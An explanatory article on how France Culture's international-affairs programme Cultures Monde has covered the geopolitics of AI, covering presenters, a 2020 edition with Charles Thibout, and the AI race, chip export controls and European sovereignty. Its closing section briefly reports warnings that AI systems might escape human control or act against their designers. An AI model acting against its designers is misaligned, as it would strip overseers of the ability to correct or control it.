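# The France Culture programme Cultures Monde on the geopolitics of artificial intelligence

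## What is Cultures Monde, and who has presented it?

Cultures Monde is an international-affairs programme on France Culture, a French public radio station. It airs on weekdays from 11 a.m. to noon. Each edition examines a current issue in particular countries or regions, with guests who are mostly researchers. The programme has also covered artificial intelligence, for instance on 30 January 2020, and political questions about which states lead, who writes the rules, and how far Europe depends on technology from outside Europe.

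France Culture is a speech station run by Radio France, the public company that also runs France Inter and France Info. It broadcasts news, history, philosophy, science, documentaries and radio drama nationwide on FM and online. In its press kit for the 2021–22 season, France Culture (2021) reported 1,583,000 daily listeners and 29 million on-demand plays a month. Three years later, France Culture (2024) put the daily audience at nearly 2 million. Neither kit gives separate figures for Cultures Monde.

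The 2021 kit also contains a statement of purpose by Sandrine Treiner, then the station's director, who wanted analysis based more on research and experience than on "self-proclaimed opinions". The podcast carries a one-line description of Cultures Monde itself, "contemporary issues according to the countries and regions of the world." Its approach is to look at one issue from many places, and the choice of issue is open, so the programme can spend one week on climate policy and another on computing.

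It is less clear when the programme began. Pod Engine's *Cultures monde*, a page in a commercial podcast directory, dates the first episode to 20 December 2010, but that is the oldest item in the podcast feed, and the programme may have aired earlier. The feed also appears to be incomplete. Pod Engine counted 583 entries in October 2026, including three for 2 October alone, because the station posted the full edition and each of its two halves separately. The programme airs every weekday outside the summer break, which makes roughly two hundred editions a year, so fifteen years should have produced about three thousand. A broadcast that is missing from the feed may therefore still have aired.

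### How a themed week works

Cultures Monde often spends several consecutive days on one subject, with a different angle or region each day. One such week was about China's New Silk Roads, better known in English as the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways, loans and trade deals that Beijing launched in 2013.

Rephonic's *Cultures monde*, a page in another podcast directory, briefly summarises three editions from that week. One covered the Middle East, where China had used the initiative to build close trade ties and regain a central role. The next day's edition covered the European Union, whose member states had once been divided over joining the initiative and had since become disillusioned. The third day's edition turned from China to Haiti, where gangs were terrorising the population, and then to New York, where Joe Biden had just addressed the United Nations General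 Assembly.

The Rephonic directory gives only relative dates, such as "2 days ago". Biden spoke at the General Assembly every September from 2021 to 2024, and the initiative turned ten in September 2023, so that month is the most likely date for the three episodes, which would then have run from Wednesday to Friday. Since the directory shows only the latest three, there may well have been one or two earlier episodes on other regions.

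The Friday news edition has kept roughly the same format since. According to Pod Engine's listing, the edition of Friday 2 October 2026 opened with a field report about radio and memory in communist Bulgaria, followed by a round table on Romania, twenty years after it joined the EU. The programme can therefore cover a subject like AI over most of a week, with a region or a problem for each day, or on a Friday in response to recent news.

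The longer treatment lets listeners compare how different places experienced the same Chinese policy, as in the two Silk Roads episodes. A single hour on "China's strategy" would probably have focused on Beijing's perspective and used the other countries as examples.

France Culture's *COP26* (2021), a press release from October 2021, is the best record of the programme's guests. It lists a week of programmes ahead of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. From Monday to Thursday, Cultures Monde covered four disputed responses to climate change: a revival of nuclear power, a border carbon tax as a weapon in trade wars, green finance, and geo-engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Each day had three different guests, twelve in all. Six held university or public research posts, and five worked at policy institutes such as Ifri and IRIS, two French think tanks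 on international relations. The twelfth had written a book on the subject. The list included no ministers or company executives, and nobody appeared simply as a campaigner.

The geo-engineering edition shows a weakness in this way of choosing guests. The programme invited a specialist in the social and security side of energy, the author, and a historian of international relations. All three could speak about who might use such a technology and who would object, but the release lists no climate physicist or engineer who could have explained whether it would work. France Culture covered that kind of question elsewhere. The same release lists an edition of *La Méthode scientifique*, the station's four o'clock science programme, on how researchers model climate tipping points and which parameters matter.

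Time is also limited. The three Silk Roads-week podcasts last between 57 minutes 54 seconds and 58 minutes 39 seconds, but in the 2023–24 schedule France Culture (2023) gave the last ten minutes of the hour, Monday to Thursday, to a repeat of the morning's international press review. If the podcast files include that repeat, three guests and a presenter share less than fifty minutes of discussion. That is enough time to explain why a government wants its own AI industry, but it leaves little time to explain how engineers train a model, or why a particular chip matters, if the guests also cover the politics. Because the panel changes every day, a specialist on Thursday cannot correct a technical claim that someone made on Monday unless the presenter brings it up again.

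Judging from one week of the programme in 2021, it is reasonable to expect its coverage of AI to feature political scientists, economists and regional specialists, and to take the technology itself mostly as given, though one week can't show how the programme treats every subject.

France Culture has also covered AI and digital technology in many programmes other than Cultures Monde. In 2021 it launched *Le Meilleur des mondes*, a weekly debate on new technologies. In July 2023 its public debates in Montpellier, which Caroline Broué hosted, included a session on AI and the "war of intelligences". A France Culture recording about AI is therefore not necessarily an edition of Cultures Monde.

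### From Delorme to Gacon, Chalandon and Chesnot

Florian Delorme, whom many listeners associate with the programme, presented it in its earlier years. In the 2021–22 schedule he presented it from Monday to Friday, and the climate release confirms that he was still doing so in the last week of October 2021. It is harder to establish when he started, because a press kit from 2021 doesn't show who was presenting in 2010.

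His successor, Julie Gacon, was already at the station. She had trained at the journalism school of Sciences Po, the Paris political-science university, and had travelled around France for a programme called *Sur la route*, according to *Julie Gacon*, her speaker page for the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques. In autumn 2021 she was presenting *Les Enjeux internationaux*, a short interview on world affairs at 6.45 a.m. By the 2023–24 season she was presenting Cultures Monde from Monday to Thursday, and Mélanie Chalandon was presenting it on Fridays.

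Delorme stopped presenting the programme at some point in those two years, probably by spring 2023. In April 2023 Satellifacts (2023), a broadcasting trade publication, announced that Emelie de Jong would replace Treiner as director of the station. Delorme signed the introduction to the summer programme, France Culture's *Un été de Grandes Traversées* (2023), as acting director. De Jong took over on 15 June, so he must have held the post that spring, and he is unlikely to have run the station while presenting a daily hour of radio.

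The autumn 2023 press kit suggests that the handover happened earlier still. In it, the station lists "Cultures Monde de Julie Gacon et Mélanie Chalandon" among the established programmes that were continuing, and leaves it out of the pages on new daily shows. If the two women had started that September, the kit would have been the place to announce it. They most likely took over at the start of the 2022–23 season, though this is an inference. The documents firmly support only that the handover came after 28 October 2021 and before the season that began in autumn 2023.

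The arrangement then held for at least three seasons. The 2024–25 schedule lists the same two presenters on the same days, as does the 2025–26 schedule that France Culture (2025) issued in August 2025. Pod Engine, a commercial directory whose page runs to October 2026, lists Christian Chesnot as a host alongside Gacon and Chalandon. If the listing is right, Chesnot joined after August 2025, but a directory is weaker evidence than the broadcaster's own schedule. It is unclear which days he presents.

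Podcast credits don't reliably show who presented a particular edition. All three summaries from the Silk Roads week list both Gacon and Chalandon, although the schedule gave them different days. French radio also uses *producteur* or *productrice* for the person who devises a programme and usually presents it, but the title can extend to people listeners may never hear. The summer 2023 kit, for example, describes the journalist Margaux Leridon as *productrice déléguée*, or delegate producer, of Cultures Monde. The printed schedule is a safer guide to who presented on a given date, though it can't account for absences due to holidays or illness.

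"Delorme's programme" accurately describes Cultures Monde at the time of its January 2020 broadcast on AI, but not from autumn 2023 onwards, which includes most of the period since ChatGPT made AI a daily news subject. In September 2026 Radio Actu's *Rentrée 2026* (2026) identified Delorme as France Culture's *délégué aux programmes*, the executive who explained the station's new schedule to the press. He no longer presents the eleven o'clock programme, though he may still have some influence over it.

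### The AI race and digital sovereignty

People who discuss AI as a matter of international politics often speak of an "AI race", a contest between states, above all the United States and China, to develop AI for economic and military advantage. They judge who is ahead by different measures, including the quality of the best models, the supply of advanced chips, the number of researchers, and how widely companies and armies use the technology. A country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. The metaphor also implies that there is a finish line and that coming second would be damaging. Some critics reject these assumptions, while others accept them but worry that governments in a hurry will skimp on safety.

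Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. If a French hospital keeps its patient records with an American cloud company, an American court might be able to order the company to hand over data, even if the servers are in France. The company can also raise its prices or withdraw the service. Sovereignty is a matter of degree. The hospital could instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and install it on its own machines. It would control its data and daily operations, but would still rely on a foreign laboratory for the next version and on foreign manufacturers for the chips.

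## Which broadcasts dealt with AI, and who spoke?

Cultures Monde devoted its edition of Thursday 30 January 2020 to AI under the title "Intelligence artificielle : vers un nouvel ordre international ?" ("Artificial intelligence: towards a new international order?"). Charles Thibout, a French political scientist who studies technology companies and their dealings with governments, lists the broadcast in his CV. It is the only Cultures Monde edition on AI whose date, title and at least one guest are known. The programme has very probably covered AI again since, but those editions are much harder to trace, and several France Culture recordings that seem to be from Cultures Monde come from other programmes.

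### The edition of 30 January 2020

Thibout lists only the broadcast's title, station, programme and date, and names no one else. He files it with his articles, op-eds and interviews without stating his role, though he was presumably a guest in the studio. Florian Delorme was the programme's regular presenter in that period, so he most likely chaired the discussion. The title, a question about whether AI is changing the balance between states, is the best evidence of what the guests were asked.

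Thibout's CV is a private record and contains at least one apparent error. Its media list is in reverse chronological order, but an article on the American approach to AI dated 3 September 2019 appears below one dated 10 September 2018, so Thibout probably typed the wrong year. There is little reason to doubt the date of the Cultures Monde entry, which appears in sequence between items from February 2020 and November 2019 and falls on a weekday, when the programme was on air.

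It is unclear whether the edition closed a themed week. If the programme followed the Monday-to-Thursday pattern of its 2021 climate week, this would have been the fourth and last part of a series that began on Monday 27 January. That series could have been about AI or something wider, such as new technologies or the decline of the post-war order, with AI taking up a single day. The broad title would suit any of these, or a stand-alone programme. Thibout had no reason to list the other three days, since he wasn't on them.

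Each edition of the 2021 climate week had three guests, so Thibout probably shared the hour with one or two other people, but their names and fields are unknown. Their fields matter for any judgement of the broadcast, because a panel of three political scientists would have had a different conversation from one that included an economist or someone who builds AI systems.

### Charles Thibout in 2020

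Thibout was editor-in-chief of *Les Matins*, France Culture's morning show, from 2018 to 2020. His CV gives only years, so it is unclear whether he still held the job when he appeared on Cultures Monde or had just left it.

He did have expertise in the subject. He was a researcher at the think tank IRIS from 2017 to 2019. In August and September 2019 he published two articles on the geopolitics of AI in peer-reviewed French journals, one on worldwide competition and the other on what he called a "geopolitics of fantasies". In the academic year of the broadcast he taught a 24-hour lecture course at Université Paris-Diderot on the geopolitics of data, covering cyberspace and AI. Three weeks after the programme, IRIS published his piece on whether Europe's AI strategy was a missed opportunity.

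The one known guest took two master's degrees in 2015, one in contemporary Western history and one in European and international affairs, and completed his doctorate in political science at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne only in 2024. His training resembles that of most guests in the climate week.

Some of the titles now given to Thibout date, or may date, from later years. From 2020 to 2023 he was a senior researcher at the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which promotes breakthrough technology in Europe, under a French scheme that places doctoral students with employers. He has also advised the French foreign ministry's planning staff, though he doesn't say since when.

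He gave evidence to a French National Assembly inquiry into digital sovereignty in November 2020 and addressed the Assembly's foreign affairs committee on the international stakes of AI in May 2024. Most of his recent academic work concerns a narrower topic, Google's relations with the French and American states. This record does not establish what he said on air in 2020.

### The seven-part set on AI as a geopolitical weapon

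A second candidate is a set of seven podcasts, "L'intelligence artificielle, une arme géopolitique" ("Artificial intelligence, a geopolitical weapon"). The library of emlyon, a French business school, recommends it on its *Podcasts* page. The librarians write that the set deals with the geopolitical side of the AI race, which reminds them of the conquest of space.

The title sounds like a Cultures Monde series, but there is no proof that any part of it comes from the programme. The librarians give no dates and don't name the guests, the presenter or the station. The school's partnership with Radio France covers France Inter as well as France Culture, and other suggestions on the page come from both stations.

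The number of parts is also evidence against a single themed week, because a Monday-to-Thursday series has four editions and a full week has only five. Seven parts would need either a series spread over two weeks or a collection, in which Radio France gathers episodes from different programmes under a new title. A collection seems more likely, and it could well include an edition of Cultures Monde, perhaps the one from January 2020.

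The seven episodes are also hard to date. The library mentions *Totémic* and *Avec philosophie*, two Radio France programmes that began in 2022, so it wrote or updated the page after they began, but the episodes could be older.

### Other France Culture programmes on AI

In his CV, Thibout lists five appearances on France Culture between 2019 and 2023, but he names Cultures Monde for only one of them. The earliest, an interview of 28 August 2019 about AI and China's ambitions, has no programme name, so it may have been on Cultures Monde, *Les Matins* or another programme.

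"Europe, Chine, États-Unis face au contrôle de l'intelligence artificielle" ("Europe, China and the United States and the control of artificial intelligence") aired on *Affaires étrangères* on 13 May 2023, a Saturday, when Cultures Monde is off the air. It is the broadcast most likely to cause confusion, because it has the same guest as the 2020 edition and much the same subject. The two programmes also had separate teams. In an internship report for Université Paris Nanterre, Barsacq (2021) describes applying to Cultures Monde, being interviewed at *Les Enjeux internationaux* and finally getting a placement at *Affaires étrangères*.

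Another France Culture episode, from early 2025, dealt with general AI, meaning a system that could match or surpass all human abilities. Sorbonne University's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) gives the episode's title in English as "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia". The guests were Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science at the university; Giada Pistilli, a philosopher who worked on AI ethics at the company Hugging Face; and Axel Cypel, a mining engineer who writes about AI. They discussed whether general AI has an agreed definition, whether it is scientifically plausible, and whether fears about it are justified.

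The university's notice is dated 4 February 2025, which may be the day of the broadcast or the day the notice was posted. The text refers to the 500-billion-dollar investment plan that Donald Trump announced on 21 January, and to the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February as still to come, so the programme probably aired in late January or early February.

The notice does not name the programme. Judging by the episode's format, it was most likely *La Science, CQFD*, France Culture's daily science programme. The episode included a report from a robotics laboratory because an AI able to do everything a person does would need a body to open a door or pick up a glass of water. In the report, Laure Soulier, a lecturer at Sorbonne University, and her doctoral student Salim Aissi explained how they had combined a large language model with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns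 by trial and error from rewards. Cultures Monde is unlikely because the episode did not start from a country or region.

The programme certainly covered AI on another occasion. *Agent based AI troublesome agent*, a notice from the Bordeaux computer-science laboratory LaBRI, lists Nathanaël Fijalkow as one of the programme's two guests on 26 March but doesn't give the year. The discussion began by comparing generative AI, which produces text or images, with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. According to the laboratory's summary, agents can make "objective decisions" and correct them on their own. "Objective" is too strong, since an agent acting without supervision can still act on a bias or a mistake.

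A 50-minute episode of *La Suite dans les idées*, a programme about ideas and research, was more philosophical. According to the description reproduced by Ircam, the Paris institute for music and sound research, the philosopher Daniel Andler discussed whether artificial intelligence is comparable to human intelligence at all, and the musician Joëlle Léandre joined him. The description includes the question of whether AI is to intelligence what a *chien-assis* (literally "sitting dog", a kind of dormer window) is to a dog.

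France Culture also covered digital news in a short daily slot, *Un monde connecté*. The station's 2023–24 press kit listed it at 8.52 a.m., with the producer of *Le Meilleur des mondes* analysing one news item a day. The 2025–26 kit still listed the slot, by François Saltiel. It could cover a new model or a dispute between two AI companies, so Cultures Monde could wait for a subject with enough of an international side to fill an hour.

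The table lists broadcasts with at least a partial date and a known guest. Only the second is confirmed as an edition of Cultures Monde.

| Date | Programme | Title or subject | Known guests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2019 | Unknown | AI in the service of China's ambitions | Thibout | Thibout |
| 30 January 2020 | Cultures Monde | "Intelligence artificielle : vers un nouvel ordre international ?" | Thibout | Thibout |
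| 2 June 2021 | *Entendez-vous l'Éco* | 5G, 6G and connected objects | Thibout | Thibout |
| 24 September 2021 | *Le Meilleur des mondes* | TikTok and Chinese tactics | Thibout | Thibout |
| 13 May 2023 | *Affaires étrangères* | Europe, China, the United States and the control of AI | Thibout | Thibout |
| Around 4 February 2025 | Probably *La Science, CQFD* | Weak AI, strong AI and general AI | Ganascia, Pistilli, Cypel; Soulier and Aissi in the report | Sorbonne University |
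| 26 March, year unknown | *La Science, CQFD* | Generative AI and AI agents | Fijalkow and one other | LaBRI |

### From the Paris summit to 2026

The Paris summit would have been an obvious occasion for Cultures Monde to cover AI. Governments and companies met at the Grand Palais on Monday 10 and Tuesday 11 February 2025, and the programme normally airs on both days. It is not known whether Julie Gacon, its regular presenter on those days, devoted an hour, or even a whole week, to AI.

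Radio France's best-documented contribution that week was on France Inter rather than France Culture. Its press release of 6 February, *IA : il faut qu'on s'parle !* (2025), announced a special day on France Inter for the Monday of the summit. The release presented the day in geopolitical terms, with American and Chinese companies growing stronger and Europe trying to establish itself as a responsible leader in technology. A listener who remembers a Radio France discussion of US-China rivalry from that Monday may therefore be thinking of France Inter.

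The surviving records show no Cultures Monde editions on AI, chips or data since January 2020, but this is more likely due to gaps in the records than to the programme ignoring these subjects. It has made well over a thousand editions since then, in years when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China and ChatGPT made AI front-page news.

Podcast directories are of little help because they show only the latest titles. At the time of the Silk Roads week, Rephonic counted 67 episodes, which is three or four months of broadcasts. Pod Engine lists five recent guests, including Hatem Nafti and David Cadier, but does not link them to specific episodes.

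Radio France's monthly guest lists are a more promising source for 2026. They name the people invited onto its stations' news and current-affairs programmes, with the date, the programme and a rough indication of the subject. The February edition, *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026), lists 1,752 different guests across three stations. Such lists can help establish who was on a given programme on a given day, which is the information missing for January 2020.

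The guest lists are less useful for showing what the guests talked about, because they have no episode titles and their subject labels are broad. The February list puts the historian Patrick Boucheron under "science and technology" and gives the novelist Jean-Marie Gustave Le Clézio the same label alongside arts and culture. Radio France says that AI generated the table of guests and a human checked it, which may explain some of the odder labels. When a political scientist on Cultures Monde has the "science and technology" label, it therefore doesn't show whether they discussed AI.

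## What did the guests argue about power, rules and sovereignty, and does it hold up?

Only the title of the Cultures Monde edition of 30 January 2020 is on record, so what the guests argued on air is unknown. The best guide is an article that Charles Thibout, the one known guest, had published four months earlier, though he may have said something different in the studio. *La compétition mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The global competition for artificial intelligence"; Thibout, 2019) set out his position in *Pouvoirs*, a French journal of constitutional and political studies.

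His argument in the article is roughly that governments believe whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, and that this belief is enough to make them compete, however much of it turns out to be true. In his account, China's Communist Party directs the companies that develop the technology, while the United States leaves the lead to its large companies and tries to win their help with money and contracts. Those American companies therefore gain power of their own, he argues, including over the many governments that have no comparable industry.

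### Why Thibout wrote of fantasies

Thibout begins with Vladimir Putin's claim in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would be "master of the world". The great powers were all publishing strategic plans, as if this set of techniques held the secret of power. Thibout notes that "compete" comes from the Latin *competere*, to agree, and the rivals did agree that the country with the most sophisticated AI would inevitably subdue the others.

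In his view, AI and nuclear weapons both increased existing hostility between states. He says AI differed because it seemed able to make one country superior in every area of human activity, or "at least that is how people present it."

The phrase "geopolitics of fantasies" comes from the title of Thibout's other peer-reviewed article of 2019. The *Pouvoirs* article probably shows what he meant, since it attributes states' efforts to a "vision fantasmatique" of AI. In French, a *fantasme* is a wish or fear that people project onto something, which is a little different from a plain falsehood. Thibout argues that political leaders understood the technology poorly and that each country saw its own hopes in it. China hoped AI would restore its imperial greatness by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Americans worried about decline and had long trusted technology to solve public problems.

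His best example is China's response to a go match. He writes that China paid little attention to AI until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Go originated in China, has old links with military tactics, and became a source of national pride under the Communists. Sixteen months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Nocetti (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, a study for the think tank Ifri, gives much the same account and calls the match China's "Sputnik moment".

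AlphaGo was good evidence that machine learning had improved quickly, though, and a government could reasonably change its plans in response. An older episode supports Thibout better. In 1982 Japan launched an 850-million-dollar project to build a new generation of computers. The Americans, afraid that Japan would succeed where they had failed, answered with a billion-dollar programme, and Britain and the European Community started their own. The countries really were competing, even though the results disappointed everyone.

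The figures quoted in this debate can also make China look like a stronger rival than it is. Thibout says the Chinese plan of 2017 had an initial budget of 22 billion dollars and aimed to create an industry worth 150 billion by 2030. Nocetti puts the plan's budget at 148 billion dollars, probably because he mistook the planned size of the industry for the budget. Thibout also repeats an American general's forecast that Chinese investment would pass 70 billion dollars by 2020, about three times what Beijing had announced, but a general who wants a bigger budget has a reason to choose the higher number.

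The claim that belief drives rivalry has held up well. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* ("How technology is redrawing the world order"), Bradford (2026), a law professor at Columbia University, quotes a Brookings Institution article, published thirteen days before the broadcast, which predicted that whoever led in AI in 2030 would rule the world until 2100. Bradford finds that governments and technology companies still widely share this view, and that the Chinese Communist Party regards losing the race as a serious threat to national security.

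It is harder to judge whether the belief is a fantasy. AI can do far more now than in 2019, and Bradford notes that in Ukraine it already helps to analyse satellite images and select targets. Thibout doesn't say how much power AI would have to give a state before the belief stopped being a fantasy, so this part of his argument is too vague to test.

### Party-led China and company-led America

Thibout calls the Chinese system a *complexe techno-partidaire* ("technology-party complex" in the English abstract of Thibout's article). The Party sets the goals and provides money, and companies and universities carry out the work. Because much AI has both civilian and military uses, the same research can serve the army. In March 2017, for example, the state planning commission chose the internet company Baidu to lead a national deep-learning laboratory. One of its partners was Beihang University,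 which coordinates much of the army's aerospace research.

The government also gave each of five companies a field to lead. Baidu got self-driving vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging, SenseTime computer vision, and iFlytek speech. Thibout says all this isn't far from what the United States did during the Cold War.

By 2019, he argues, Washington had given up that role. It offered subsidies, tax breaks and contracts, and hoped that companies would share what they invented. He calls this an "anti-strategy" and thinks the companies helped to write it because it suited them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Pentagon's innovation board while he was a technical adviser to Google's parent company and one of its directors. He also chaired the commission that Congress set up on AI and national security. In 2017–18 the big technology companies employed 450 lobbyists,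 of whom 364 had worked in the White House, Congress or a federal department or agency.

The companies and the government did not always want the same thing. Google opened an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, when Washington already feared losing its technological lead to China. Amazon and Microsoft announced similar centres in Shanghai the next year. Thibout saw no sign that the American authorities would restrict such expansion.

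Nocetti agrees that the United States had no real strategy, but adds that the companies' own staff were a further constraint. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone images. Two months later Google ended its involvement. Thibout cites the same contract as evidence of how close Google and the Pentagon were, but doesn't mention the protest.

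Thibout's account of the United States has not held up well. According to a January 2026 note from IRIS, the think tank where he is an associate researcher, Washington has banned the export of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. That year Congress also set aside 39 billion dollars for chip factories in the United States. Companies taking the money had to agree not to expand production in China for ten years. These measures are much closer to the directed industrial policy that Thibout saw only in China.

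However, he was right that American policy was inconsistent. In 2025 the US government banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Chinese government responded by telling companies there not to buy it. In December, the US government approved sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share, but continued to withhold Nvidia's best chips. These sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will decide who rules the world, and at least some American officials seem to see AI as one export industry among others.

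The Chinese half of the comparison has held up better, though mostly for hardware. IRIS describes a coordinated effort around Huawei to design and make AI chips without foreign suppliers, though it was still about four years behind Nvidia. State direction explains less about the models. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised the industry in early 2025, was not among the five companies the government had picked. Thibout also writes that the laboratories and universities in his example all have structural ties to the Party. That is probably true of most large Chinese organisations, so these ties don't show who makes the decisions.

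### Can states still control the companies?

Thibout concludes that state-centred theories of world politics no longer explain the AI race well, because companies have become international actors. They own undersea cables and data centres, and many governments can get advanced AI only if a company agrees to supply it.

Bradford accepts that these companies have more economic and political influence than most states. She gives the example of Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off his Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. But she thinks states keep the final say because they can use force to apply their laws. A company can't complete a merger that the authorities oppose, or sell a product that the law forbids. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that his company might stay out of the European Union because of its rules, but he withdrew the threat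 within days. Bradford also quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who asked which would still exist in a hundred years, Facebook or France.

She therefore thinks the real issue is whether governments want to use their power. In the United States, technology companies argue that regulating them would help China, and many members of Congress agree. Her account supports Thibout's on this point, because if politicians believe the country is in a race, the companies competing in it can ask not to be regulated.

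Seven years later, his claim that companies act as powers in world affairs looks right, and the Starlink case is a stronger example than any he had in 2019. He was wrong to expect that Washington would let these companies expand abroad without restriction.

### Is the race real, and who is ahead?

Some writers think the AI race is already producing a new world order. Confrontations Europe's *L'IA nous amène à une nouvelle géopolitique bipolaire* (2025) ("AI is leading us to a new bipolar geopolitics") puts the United States' share of digital companies' research spending at 62 percent and China's at 15 percent and growing quickly. Europe has less than 10 percent and is losing ground. In 2019 Nocetti reported a similar view, which he traces to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, that the United States and China were too far ahead for anyone to catch.

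Nocetti himself was more cautious, especially about China. He said Chinese agencies were competing for AI money, and that earlier national plans for cars and semiconductors hadn't made the country dominant in either. He also stressed how much China and the United States depended on each other. Baidu and Tencent had laboratories on the American west coast, and Google worked with Chinese universities.

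In more recent figures, each country leads in some areas. According to Bradford, private investment in AI in 2024 was almost twelve times as high in the United States as in China, and American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, against 10 percent for Chinese ones. China leads in patents, citations of AI research, and open models that anyone can download. Its models now underlie more applications worldwide than American ones. She concludes that no country can become the only AI superpower, because each depends on supply chains that it can't fully control.

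The American advantage in computing hasn't stopped China from catching up. Bradford says the United States is ahead but China is closing the gap quickly, and IRIS describes DeepSeek's early 2025 model as almost as good as existing models such as ChatGPT. Anyone who calls the race decisive has to explain how a shrinking lead would become lasting dominance. That might happen if AI soon speeds up its own development enough, but the size of the lead doesn't show that it will.

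Export controls have also done less than Washington hoped. IRIS offers two explanations for DeepSeek's success. The company may have obtained banned chips through other countries, and Nvidia's sales to Singapore did rise by 740 percent in 2024. Or it may have trained a good model on the weaker chips it could buy legally. The controls failed in either case, but better enforcement would help only against smuggling.

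China has controls of its own. It produces about 70 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, and in 2025 it quickly persuaded Washington to drop plans for much higher tariffs by threatening to limit exports. A 2020 law also allows Beijing to block exports of key technologies on national security grounds.

Nocetti was therefore right about interdependence, although it now takes a different form from the shared laboratories of 2019. He was less right in thinking that China used its AI mostly at home, which is no longer true of its open models. The race is real in the sense that both governments now restrict what the other can buy, but there is much less evidence that either will win it outright.

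### Europe's "third way"

Thibout's titles from this period suggest that he doubted Europe's chances. The "missed opportunity" in his February 2020 piece is *acte manqué* in French, a phrase that also means a Freudian slip. In March 2021 he wrote about Europe's "regulatory powerlessness" towards American technology companies. The title of his *Le Monde* article that June says Europe was struggling to map out its "third way" on AI.

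The *Pouvoirs* article gives some of Thibout's reasons. France planned to invest 1.5 billion euros in AI by the end of Emmanuel Macron's first term, and Germany 3 billion by 2025. Thibout thought these sums were too small to compete with Chinese money or American technology. European governments were also relying on the companies they might need to regulate. France's AI strategy treated DeepMind as a favoured partner, and Diego Piacentini, a former Apple and Amazon executive, ran Italy's digital policy from 2016 to 2018.

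Nocetti explained that the third way was meant to be a European alternative to the self-regulation American companies preferred and to China's authoritarian central control. Europe would set ethical rules for AI, as it had for personal data in 2018 with its privacy law, the GDPR. Critics told him that the talk of ethics hid a lack of agreement among member states about industrial policy, investment and training. Nocetti thought this only partly fair, since 52 experts had already drafted ethical guidelines for the European Commission. He was more worried that European cities were buying Chinese surveillance systems while their governments promoted privacy abroad.

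Bradford makes the strongest case for the European approach. She has long argued that regulation is a form of power, through what she calls the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules, and building one product that meets them is often cheaper than building a separate version for each market. An AI developer might apply European rules everywhere to avoid training a second model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive and binding law on AI, so it could influence systems well beyond Europe.

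Bradford says this holds only if the EU actually applies the law. When she wrote in 2026, the EU was revising the act to reduce the burden on companies and help European industry compete. Nobody can yet say how much of the effect will survive the revision. If the EU weakens its rules because it fears falling behind, it will have given in to the race to which its third way was meant to be an alternative.

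Pressure from Washington makes this more likely. In December 2020, *L'Express* ran an interview with Thibout under a headline predicting that the United States would react if the EU went after American companies. That prediction has held up. Bradford reports that the United States increasingly uses economic coercion to bring Europeans into line, and that they are trying to depend less on American technology as a result.

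Rules also can't guarantee supply. The EU can make a company obey its law or leave, but it can't make another government let that company sell there. Ifri's *Artificial intelligence*, a page collecting the institute's work on the subject, quotes a 2026 Bloomberg report about an American ban affecting two models from the US company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable. The ban alarmed US allies, where banks, law firms and government offices were rushing to adopt such software. Ifri researcher Mathilde Velliet said the ban had made real a risk that was "on everyone's mind outside of the US". Even a brief ban would show a bank that it needs a second supplier.

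Thibout had worried about dependence on American companies, but in this case the American government was the problem. Velliet expects Mistral, the French company she calls Europe's only large AI developer, to benefit in the long run. Bradford doubts that Europe can match the United States or China in large language models. She would rather it focus on using AI in industries where neither country has a built-in advantage. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Neither superpower has an equivalent, so ASML may give Europe more leverage than the AI Act does, at least for now.

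### Loss of human control

Thibout's *Pouvoirs* article covers autonomous weapons, including a South Korean robot sentry that can identify a target and open fire without a human operator. It doesn't discuss whether AI systems might escape human control altogether. Nocetti mentions the idea briefly, citing Henry Kissinger's warning that intelligent machines might act against their designers.

Bradford takes the risk of uncontrollable AI more seriously. She wants every government to treat it as a priority and thinks the race makes this harder because it destroys the trust states would need to manage the danger together. It is not known whether anyone raised the subject on Cultures Monde in January 2020.
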